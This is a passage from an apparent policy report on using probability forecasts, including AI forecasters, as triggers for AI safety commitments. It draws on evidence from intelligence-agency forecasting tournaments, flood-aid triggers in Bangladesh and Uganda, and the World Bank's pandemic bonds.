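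Because models' horizons are growing fast, errors in measuring their level shift the forecast crossing date by only a few months. ErnestScribbler finds that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, which brings the date forward by one to two months if horizons double every 3.6 months. A larger possible error, a factor of 2.3, would move it by about four months. It would be more worrying if more skilled people set the human times for METR's harder tasks, because this could distort the measured growth rate as well as the level. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

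The measure may also become less useful over time. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and METR's November update describes the relevant capabilities as harder to measure. A commitment that relies on the trend would need funding for new and longer tasks, just as the invented commitment needs funding for a yearly trial.

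### How AI forecasters compare with people

Abaluck's proposal relies on AI systems that forecast at least as well as skilled people. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best models forecast only about as well as the median member of the public. Systems built specially for forecasting have since done better. They break a question into parts, search the news and combine several models' answers.

A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several such systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half of the score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half comes from "market" questions, which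 are taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions for the first time.

The superforecasters in this comparison last answered questions in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done since. This reliance on an estimate is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute accepts that the estimate grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

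Dominus (2026) finds in *The Copier Line* that an AI system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the current market price, which the benchmark gives to every entrant. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it. This matters for triggers because most catastrophes have no well-traded market to copy and no long series of past events of the kind that dataset questions use.

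Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison, because professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots and the bots can't see their forecasts. A score of zero means the ten best bots and ten professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, far too small a gap to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

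In the spring results, the bots were ahead on numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, but behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The yes-or-no result is more relevant to triggers, which usually need a yes-or-no forecast, but Metaculus cautions that these samples are small.

Evidence from live contests is more convincing than results on old questions. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025), at the investment firm Bridgewater, reported in November 2025 that their system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. But in *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says it distrusts claims of parity based on events that have already happened, because information about the outcome can leak into a system's research. Live results have changed some minds. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with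 the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but could point to the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which bots then held five of the top ten places.

AI forecasters would make forecast-based triggers more practical even if they were only as accurate as human forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander gets a forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters may need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. At that price, a regulator could repeat hundreds of forecasts every day and see immediately when a probability changes.

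But the contests mostly cover events a few months away, and Alexander notes that there is much less evidence on long-term or truly strange events. Two AI systems gave him probabilities of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty that slows AI and relies on cryptographic checks of data centres. Both forecasts make the treaty very unlikely, but if they were forecasts of a catastrophe, a commitment triggered at 1.5% would take effect under one and not the other.

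### Telling 0.8% from 0.2%

The cost-loss rule can put the threshold for action below 1%. A regulator might then need to know whether the probability of a disaster is 0.8%, which justifies a safeguard, or 0.2%, which doesn't. Nobody can tell from one outcome, since the most likely result in both cases is no disaster.

A long enough record would settle it. If a forecaster gives N independent events the same probability p, and p is right, the expected number that happen is

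N × p

With 1,000 questions, about 8 events are expected if the true rate is 0.8%, and about 2 if it is 0.2%. If the regulator concludes that the rate is 0.2% when three or fewer events happen, it will be wrong about 4% of the time if the true rate is 0.8%, and about 14% of the time if it is 0.2%. With only 100 questions, the expected counts are 0.8 and 0.2, and the most likely count is zero in both cases.

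Collecting 1,000 questions about catastrophes is impractical. Asking about four possible disasters at each of five companies would give 20 questions a year, so reaching 1,000 would take 50 years. Monthly forecasts wouldn't speed this up, because twelve forecasts about the same year's disaster all resolve together. The questions also aren't independent, since an attack that one company's model makes possible is probably possible with a rival's model too. And about eight of the disasters would have to happen for the record to support a forecast of 0.8%.

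Scoring rules don't make up for the shortage of disasters to test forecasts against. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.2% gets a Brier score of 0.000004 and a forecast of 0.8% gets 0.000064, a difference that larger errors on ordinary questions would outweigh. A forecaster who gives every disaster a probability of zero gets a perfect score until the first one happens. A company that wanted to avoid triggering its safety commitments could hire such a forecaster and accurately report that the forecaster had an excellent record.

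Abaluck proposes testing forecasters on more frequent events and then trusting them on rare ones. There is little evidence that this works. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The most accurate forecasters did not tend towards high or low estimates, so picking them would not have settled how large the risk is. They may still be better than others at judging rare events, but the tournament can't show whether they are.

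Forecasters in the novice trial study also disagreed widely. Among all 77, the median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people Parry and colleagues identified as having predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18%, and the middle half still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. The full panel's range narrowed considerably after members saw the trial result and one another's forecasts. A narrower range would make a trigger based on these forecasts more stable, but forecasters can also converge on a wrong number.

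An analyst can instead divide the disaster into steps and estimate each one. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In one scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza and to design worrying attack plans. The estimated yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, though with high uncertainty.

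Breaking a forecast into steps is useful because a laboratory trial can measure one of them, the share of people who gain the skill. Nobody can run a trial to measure how many of those people want to start an epidemic. The errors also multiply. If an estimate has four steps and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction, so an estimate of 0.8% could mean anything from 0.05% to 13%. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's plan for work after the 2022 tournament, still listed better ways of obtaining low-probability forecasts among its research aims.

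Forecasts at higher probabilities are much easier to check. About 30 independent questions are enough to distinguish a probability of 20% from one of 5%, far fewer than it takes to distinguish 0.8% from 0.2% with similar confidence, even though the ratio is the same. A panel that forecasts benchmark scores, the results of laboratory trials and the abilities of new models could build up a record of that size in a year or two.

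## Did intelligence agencies' forecasting programmes work, and did anyone use them?

US intelligence agencies funded tournaments in which volunteers predicted political events up to a year ahead with surprising accuracy. But analysts and policymakers made almost no use of such forecasts, and most of the programmes have closed. The accuracy is encouraging because a forecast trigger would need forecasters to answer the same kind of question. The lack of use could count for or against triggers, since a trigger makes people act on a forecast they might prefer to ignore.

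### The ACE tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five research teams competed each year to find the best way to collect and combine people's probability estimates. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers gave the project over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

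ACE forecasters predicted, for example, who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012 and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most events were more than a month but less than a year away, and the organizers chose questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. ACE is therefore good evidence about forecasts near a 20% trigger, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can tell a 0.8% risk from a 0.2% one.

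The project looked for talented forecasters, put them in teams, and gave them a short course in probability that taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Teams did better than people working alone in all four years. At the end of each year the project moved its most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, into elite teams of their own. They stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, whereas their scores should have fallen the following year if they had just been lucky.

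The project also worked hard on how to combine forecasts. Its best method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the group's average away from 50%. The reason for the push is that each person has only some of the available information and is cautious because of it, while the group as a whole knows more than its average member. If p is the group's average, a simple version of the adjustment is

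adjusted forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where the exponent a comes from past results. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* gives the example of an 80% average that became 95% and a 30% average that became 15%, which is roughly what an exponent of 2 does. The full method was as much as 60% more accurate than the plain average of a control group.

With an exponent of 2, an average forecast of 20% becomes about 6%, so the adjustment alone can determine whether a panel sets off a 20% trigger. An exponent that suits elections and border clashes may not suit AI, and for catastrophes that have never happened, there are no past results to estimate one from.

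The tournament also gives some support for setting exact trigger levels. When Mellers and colleagues rounded the superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10%, accuracy fell significantly, so the finer distinctions contained information. US intelligence analysts normally use a scale with only seven steps, from "remote" to "almost certainly".

### Did volunteers beat analysts who had secret information?

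The published evidence supports a weaker version of the well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The claim became popular after November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported a figure of about 30% from a participant in the project.

US intelligence staff traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market over a classified network, using points instead of money. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). An IARPA study compared it with several of the Good Judgment Project's methods on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say the project's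 best method was 34.7% more accurate. If the market had a Brier score of 0.20, for example, the project's volunteers would have scored about 0.13.

But that method used thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. It also weighted and adjusted their forecasts, which the analysts' market did not. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) looked at the study's other results and found that the volunteers' advantage depended on how the project combined their forecasts.

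| Volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best method: a weighted and adjusted poll | 34.7% better |
| The volunteers' own prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average | Notably worse |
| Superforecasters alone | Not compared |

The researchers picked the best method after seeing the results, which normally makes the winner look better than it is, though several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. A year later, a prediction market for superforecasters did about as well as the same weighted poll. Superforecasters would therefore plausibly have beaten the analysts' market too, but nobody tested the two groups on the same questions.

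It is also unclear how much the analysts in the market knew about the questions they traded on. A commenter on the review pointed out that traders chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. Classified markets also tend to have too little trading, because only people with clearance can take part.

The comparison suggests that secret information gave analysts no overwhelming advantage on these questions. I am wary of extending that to AI companies, because newspapers covered most of the events in the tournament, whereas only the developer may know an unreleased model's test results. Abaluck's proposal to give forecasters inside access is still worth testing, even though outsiders did well on Russian elections.

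Samotin and colleagues report that polls, in which people state a probability, were more accurate than the analysts' market. If a commitment has to use a market, the market's design can affect its accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. A market with an automated trader that always offers a price was more accurate than one in which participants could trade only with each other.

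### How good are analysts' own forecasts?

Intelligence agencies mostly produce written reports, which are hard to score because they seldom give numbers. In one test, researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 US reports and turned each into a question on the analysts' market. Experienced analysts then read the reports and judged what probability they implied for each question. On average, the market's probability was 0.30 away from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), compared with 0.42 for the reports.

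The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. At least two of them read the report for 83 of the questions, and for 22 of these their answers differed by at least 50 percentage points. A report can't work as a trigger if one reader takes it to mean 20% and another takes it to mean 70%.

This vagueness makes the test less convincing. The readers gave their own forecasts before opening each report, and these were about as accurate as the market's. Researchers have noted that the readers who forecast best also extracted the most accurate probabilities from the reports, so the reports' scores may partly reflect the readers' own skill. The analysts who wrote the reports might have done better if asked for numbers.

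The market was more accurate than its rivals but evidently still badly calibrated. Only 4 of the 35 events it gave a 20–40% probability happened, as did only 4 of the 15 it gave 60–80%. Triggers set in either range would have caused many more false alarms than the stated probabilities implied. However, the sample is small and the questions seem to have been unusually hard.

David Mandel, a psychologist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, scored about 1,500 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy. In Policy Options, Mandel described the findings as grounds for cautious optimism.

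An underconfident analyst's probabilities are too close to 50%. Events given an 80% chance might happen 90% of the time, and events given a 20% chance might happen only 10% of the time. A 20% trigger would then fire too readily and an 80% trigger too late. Analysts may hedge because they expect to be held to account, and a forecaster whose number can halt a product launch would have the same reason to hedge. A long enough record makes it possible to correct for underconfidence, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts.

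Most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good they are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, a later paper on the Canadian research. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies don't track accuracy systematically either. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman say in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that, in their experience, many intelligence staff resist measurement and would rather have colleagues review the reasoning.

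IARPA followed ACE with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2017. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how three research groups competed to combine human judgement with forecasts from statistical models. One group's system, SAGE, collected forecasts from 1,085 people on 398 questions over eight months and was more accurate than a comparison system without machine forecasts. Its models were much more limited than the AI forecasters that now rival superforecasters, so the result is of little use for predicting how today's systems would perform.

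### How far ahead the evidence reaches

Forecasts are less accurate for more distant events. In Tetlock's account of ACE, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so choosing better forecasters could add about 200 days of warning. In his earlier research on political experts, accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

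The ACE tournament tested forecasts over periods long enough to build safeguards that take nine months, but not long enough to write a law that takes two years or to build a new generation of secure data centres. It is only indirect evidence about forecasts for those longer projects, and the record of longer forecasts about AI is discouraging.

### What became of the programmes

The analysts' prediction market began as a research project and needed a permanent agency to run it. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the US agencies' joint assessments, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a regular service was not their job, and funding ran out in 2020. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total, which is about one citation for every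 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts.

Although the Good Judgment Project's methods won the tournament, they fared no better inside the agencies. The agencies circulated the project's training course, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from its polls in a finished report.

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, June 2022) reported that the National Intelligence Council had announced another crowd-forecasting pilot. MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023) and the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Collaborative Intelligence* (December 2024) still argued for adopting such platforms, which suggests that the pilot had not led to an established service.

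A public platform lasted longer but changed hands twice. It started as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022. RAND then took it over and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). At the relaunch in September 2024, RAND wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on US policy questions, and was still promoting it in similar terms in May 2025.

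The platform has since closed, although it could evidently attract forecasters and resolve questions. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts there, and 298 of the 409 questions received a score. RAND keeps a read-only archive of the questions and the forecasters' scores, with a notice that gives no date or reason for the closure.

Britain's version is called Cosmic Bazaar. A 2021 article from *The Economist*, copied in *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging in each morning to forecast events such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, titled its chapter on the programme "A model for success?". It is still hard to tell whether the programme works, because the results are not public and little has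 been published since about whether officials use it or whether it still runs.

If a company had named INFER as the source for its forecast trigger in 2022, that source would have had a new operator by 2024 and been gone a few years later. The commitment would then have lapsed without anyone deciding to end it. Anyone writing a forecast trigger should therefore name a second source and specify what happens if both disappear. For instance, the company could be required to treat the trigger as met after three months without a forecast, which would give it a reason to keep the panel funded.

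### Why hardly anyone used the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022, all of whom knew the analysts' market or ACE. They sorted the obstacles the interviewees mentioned into five groups.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
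| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers didn't see how a probability should change what they did |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and their readers didn't know the forecasts' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they couldn't follow |

Officials have career reasons to resist prediction markets, which give a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's and record who was wrong. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would be apprehensive about that record, and Tetlock has suggested that US tournaments lapsed because they exposed how inaccurate seasoned professionals were. The programmes also lacked an owner, and another interviewee remarked that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible."

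Many decision-makers also thought the forecasters were answering the wrong question. One interviewee said that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Others wanted the reasoning behind a number, which neither the market nor ACE systematically supplied. Several wanted a senior "champion" who would ask to see the forecasts, to give analysts a reason to include them.

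Ignoring numbers can contribute to bad decisions, though. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. According to Mellers and colleagues, the chiefs' report told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds than that. The invasion failed, and the officer who wrote the report later thought the wording had contributed to the mistake.

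The percentages in the table are rough because they come from only 25 interviewees, so 60% is 15 people and 48% is 12. Many interviewees had links to forecasting projects and may have viewed forecasts more favourably than most of their colleagues did. They were mainly asked how to make new forecasting initiatives permanent, which invites suggestions for the future more than explanations of what went wrong. Few people may have complained that the platforms were hard to use because few had tried them. Still, the gap between the top three obstacles and the other two is too large to be chance, which suggests that a better website would not have kept the market going.

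Forecasts often go unused outside government too. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact", according to its former chief technology officer in Asterisk (2026). In 2021 the prediction market Kalshi offered weekly questions on Covid cases and vaccination, the kind of market that academics had long recommended. Each attracted only about $8,000 of trading, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them.

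The market's forecasts weren't very good either. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the market put the chance of Germany exceeding 35,000 cases at 3%, and Germany went on to exceed that number. Low demand and low accuracy can reinforce each other, though a regulator that depended on the market price would at least create some demand.

Asterisk finds that prediction markets work better for risks already in the news, such as wars. Journalists quote the prices, and energy traders and shipping companies can act on them. But a story has to be large before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price. These markets are therefore better at tracking a known danger than at giving the first warning of a new one, and a forecast trigger would most need that first warning.

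### The market that politicians stopped in a day

Politicians can also reject a forecasting programme before it produces any forecasts. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded contracts on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. The project's website listed a contract on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat among its examples.

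On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the plan as government-sponsored betting on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, resigned soon afterwards. The market never opened, so its accuracy was never tested. The critics objected mainly to letting people profit from murder, rather than to the market's likely accuracy, and some feared that terrorists could trade on their own plans.

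A market in AI catastrophes would be open to the same attack. Abaluck's example of a biological contract pays out if an incident kills at least a million people, which a senator could easily condemn at a press conference. The intelligence agencies' later market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, and it lasted a decade on a classified network.

A regulator could avoid most of the problem by polling a paid panel instead of running a market. It could also ask about capabilities, since few people would be outraged by a forecast of how many novices will complete a harmless laboratory task.

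### Would an automatic trigger solve the problem?

An automatic trigger would remove some of the obstacles that the interviewees described. Under a commitment with a 30% trigger, a company would have to build its safeguards if the forecast were 40% but not if it were 20%, so nobody could dismiss the difference as irrelevant. The commitment would also name an institute to produce the forecast and set a budget for it. Use of the forecast would not depend on analysts risking their careers to cite it or on a champion who kept asking for it.

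But someone has to agree to the trigger first, which requires much more trust than reading a forecast does. One interviewee said most readers of intelligence thought such percentages too "squishy" to base decisions on. An official who holds that view has no reason to object to a forecast in a report, but has good reason to oppose a rule that requires acting on it. If the rule passes anyway, the official may narrow the definition of the event, cut the panel's funding or repeal the rule after its first false alarm.

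Under an automatic rule, people therefore argue earlier about whether to trust forecasts, but the rule doesn't settle the argument. That could still be an improvement, because people can debate a rule calmly before any particular product is at stake, and breaking a rule is more visible than ignoring a memo. But sceptics who expect the rule to bind them will probably insist on a trigger level so high that it is hardly ever reached.

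Samotin and colleagues asked about a compromise in which analysts would have to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of interviewees supported this. One thought it would stop people from cherry-picking as a report moved up the chain of command. Opponents feared that analysts would treat it as a box to tick, or that making it compulsory would cause resentment and damage the forecasts' reputation in the long run.

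An AI commitment could work in the same way. Suppose the panel in the invented commitment puts the chance of the trial result at 24%. The developer would have 30 days either to start on its safeguards or to publish its own probability and its reasons for not starting. If it publishes 8% and the trial meets the mark, its Brier score is 0.85, against 0.58 for the panel. If the trial falls short, the developer scores 0.006 and the panel 0.058.

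After a few years of such results, outsiders could see whether the developer's objections had been sound. Requiring a number also makes it harder for the developer to comply by repeating the same paragraph every time. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) makes a similarly modest case for intelligence agencies, presenting forecasting as an addition to the methods analysts already use.

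The compromise is much weaker than an automatic trigger when it matters most. A developer determined to release a model can publish its 8% forecast, carry on, and accept a bad score a year later. The rule would be better suited to extra testing or early planning, where a wrong refusal does little harm, than to safeguards that have to be working before a dangerous model exists.

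## What has happened when forecasts triggered aid payments or budget rules?

Disaster agencies have agreed in advance to spend money when a forecast passes a set level. In Bangladesh in 2020, such a rule got cash to flooded households about three months sooner than in the previous year. Rules that limit forecast budget deficits have worked less well, largely because governments make the forecasts themselves. The World Bank's pandemic bonds were triggered by observations rather than forecasts, and paid out for Covid-19 only after the virus had spread around the world.

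### How a forecast releases aid money

Aid agencies normally raise money after a disaster and deliver help weeks or months later. Under anticipatory action, they make the main decisions beforehand. CERF, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, describes four parts: a trigger based on reliable forecasts, a list of activities that staff can finish before the disaster's full impact, money that the fund releases as soon as the trigger is met, and a plan for learning from the result.

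The Red Cross writes similar plans, called early action protocols, for events expected about once every five years. Each one covers the costs of staying ready each year, storing supplies in advance, and taking the early action itself. According to PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols*, the money for early action becomes available only when the trigger is met. Drought plans work in much the same way, but with months of warning instead of days.

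Agencies activated forecast-triggered aid plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025, releasing almost $120 million and reaching 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). Forecast triggers are routine in this field, although the sums are small.

### The Bangladesh floods of 2020

The UN's plan for the Jamuna River had two triggers, both based on forecasts for a single measuring station at Bahadurabad. The readiness trigger started preparations if a ten-day forecast gave more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would stay above a one-in-five-year level for three days. The activation trigger committed the World Food Programme (WFP) to paying households if a five-day forecast put the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's "danger level".

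| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July | The ten-day forecast met the readiness trigger. Staff began phoning households to check their details |
| 11 July | The five-day forecast met the activation trigger, predicting that the river would cross the level on 15 July |
| 14 July | The river crossed the level a day early. WFP paid more than half of the households |
| 16 July | The river peaked at Bahadurabad, 44 cm above the trigger level |
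| 15–30 July | WFP paid the remaining households |

WFP's *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits* reports that the 4 July forecast released $5.2 million from the UN fund. The fund approved the allocation within four hours, its fastest ever, because officials had already endorsed the projects and prepared the approval letters. Nobody had to persuade a senior official that a 50% chance was worth acting on. The need to do so had been a common obstacle in the intelligence agencies.

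WFP sent 4,500 taka, then about $53, to each of 23,434 poor households, enough for about two weeks of food. The money arrived an average of seven days before the water peaked in the recipient's area. In the 2019 flood, payments from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

### What the early payments achieved

WFP had too little time to set up payments with several companies, so it used only one mobile-money provider. Households without a working account at that provider got nothing, even if they were on the same lists and lived in the same villages as households that were paid. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) used these excluded households as a comparison group in *The Importance of Being Early?* Ten to twelve weeks after the flood, they surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded. In a second survey, five months after the payments,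 they asked a smaller sample about hunger during the flood. The table adds the estimated effect of the payment to the comparison group's average.

| Outcome | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
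| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Paid households also lost about 10% fewer livestock. By five months, the other households had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, but adults in paid households were still eating better.

The comparison was not randomized, and people in the paid households had slightly more schooling. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the welfare benefits were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost property were no longer statistically significant. The large effect on hunger also relies on people's memories of what happened five months earlier.

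The study compares early cash with no cash, so it doesn't show that paying before a flood is better than paying within a few days after it. Pople and colleagues found only weak evidence that each extra day of warning helped. Much of the gain could have come from having the money ready, which is also possible with a trigger based on observed flooding. The best evidence that acting on the forecast helped is that more of the households that received cash moved people and animals before the flood peaked, which later payments couldn't have helped them do.

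### How planners chose the threshold

Planners derived the 0.85-metre figure from river records and a survey of houses. According to Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, a one-in-ten-year flood, based on 55 years of measurements, reaches 1 metre above the danger level. In the places surveyed, that was also about the height at which water reached the floor of a typical house and people had to leave. The five-day forecast was usually wrong by 15–30 cm, so the planners subtracted 15 cm as a safety margin. AI companies' policies include similar margins, but the planners had measured the error theirs was meant to cover.

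The margin may still have been too small. Pople and colleagues describe the river forecasts as very accurate, but Hassan finds that they were 30–40 cm too low four to five days ahead. The 2020 flood was high enough that the error didn't matter, but a flood that peaked only 20 cm above the trigger level could have arrived without setting it off.

The level was also out of date. The river rose above it in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, which would be extremely unlikely if the yearly chance were still close to 10%. Hassan suggests that climate change and silt in the channel may be why. Using only the records since 1991 raises the one-in-ten-year level by 20 cm. Planners therefore have to update the threshold even for a river with half a century of data, and AI capabilities change much faster.

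Hassan also checked how the two triggers would have worked together since 1987. The river reached the activation level after two of the five readiness signals, so 60% of the signals were false alarms. It reached the activation level five times, so three of these floods had no readiness signal. The planners could tolerate this poor record because a false readiness alarm led to little more than some phone calls, and the activation trigger could release the money without a readiness signal. Five events are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms or missed floods well.

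In Uganda, the Red Cross began its flood planning by asking disaster managers how many false alarms they would accept. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes workshops where the managers discussed the consequences of acting in time, failing to act, and acting in vain. Each manager then said how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain. They agreed on about five for handing out water-purification supplies, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground. They dropped evacuation from the plan because about a quarter of them would not accept a single false alarm for it.

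The planners then worked out which forecast probability would keep false alarms below half. They counted an action as successful if a flood came while it still offered protection, which was 30 days for the water supplies and 90 for the trenches. This is more forgiving than normal forecast scoring, which would treat a flood five days late as a miss. The same rule would suit AI safeguards that last for years.

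The forecasts and river measurements overlapped for only 2,014 days. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues resampled this record 10,000 times to estimate the risk that more than half of the alarms would be false in the long run.

| Forecast probability that triggers action | Estimated risk that more than half of actions are in vain |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 18% |

Raising the trigger from 30% to 70% hardly reduced the risk, because there was too little data to show how much better the higher forecasts were. A higher threshold would also have missed more floods. The managers' own figure of 50% is uncertain too. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues note that people often say 50% when they mean they don't know.

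The Red Cross introduced a simpler type of protocol in 2022, and only five had been activated by June 2025. According to IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), the hazard arrived in three cases: a cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and a heatwave in Greece. Two of those three activations came much closer to the event than planned, so just one of the five was both correct and on time. The review lists keeping communities' trust after false activations as one of the conditions for the programme's survival.

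The schemes have continued despite such results. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) records that the UN plan in Bangladesh was activated again in 2024 and revised in 2025. For flash floods, which are harder to predict, WFP now checks rainfall forecasts as well as river levels to reduce false alarms. Planners can't eliminate false alarms, and Thompson and Gibbins (2026) argue that planners have to design the whole system around the probabilities of different outcomes. One of their concerns is "basis risk", the chance that the trigger and the harm don't match.

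### Pandemic bonds that waited for deaths

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had severe basis risk, although its trigger used only observed events. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds to investors and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Donor governments paid most of the high interest that investors received. If a pandemic met the trigger conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries.

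For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak
- at least 250 people had died
- at least 20 of the deaths were in a second country
- confirmed cases were still growing fast enough, including in the poorest countries

The conditions protected investors from paying for small or already fading outbreaks, but they also delayed the money. The outbreak's official start date was 31 December 2019, so nothing could be paid before late March. The growth condition delayed payment further because the poorest countries had few tests and so recorded few cases. The firm that did the calculations confirmed on 17 April that all the conditions had been met, 108 days after the start date and 78 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. By then about 150,000 people were known to have died worldwide. The facility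 paid about $196 million to 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each.

The trigger's weakness was already clear from an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The outbreak killed more than 2,200 people from 2018 to 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because the virus never killed 20 people in a second country. The facility did send money from a separate cash fund. In 2019 Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* that the bonds had been designed to fail. The bank did not issue any more of them.

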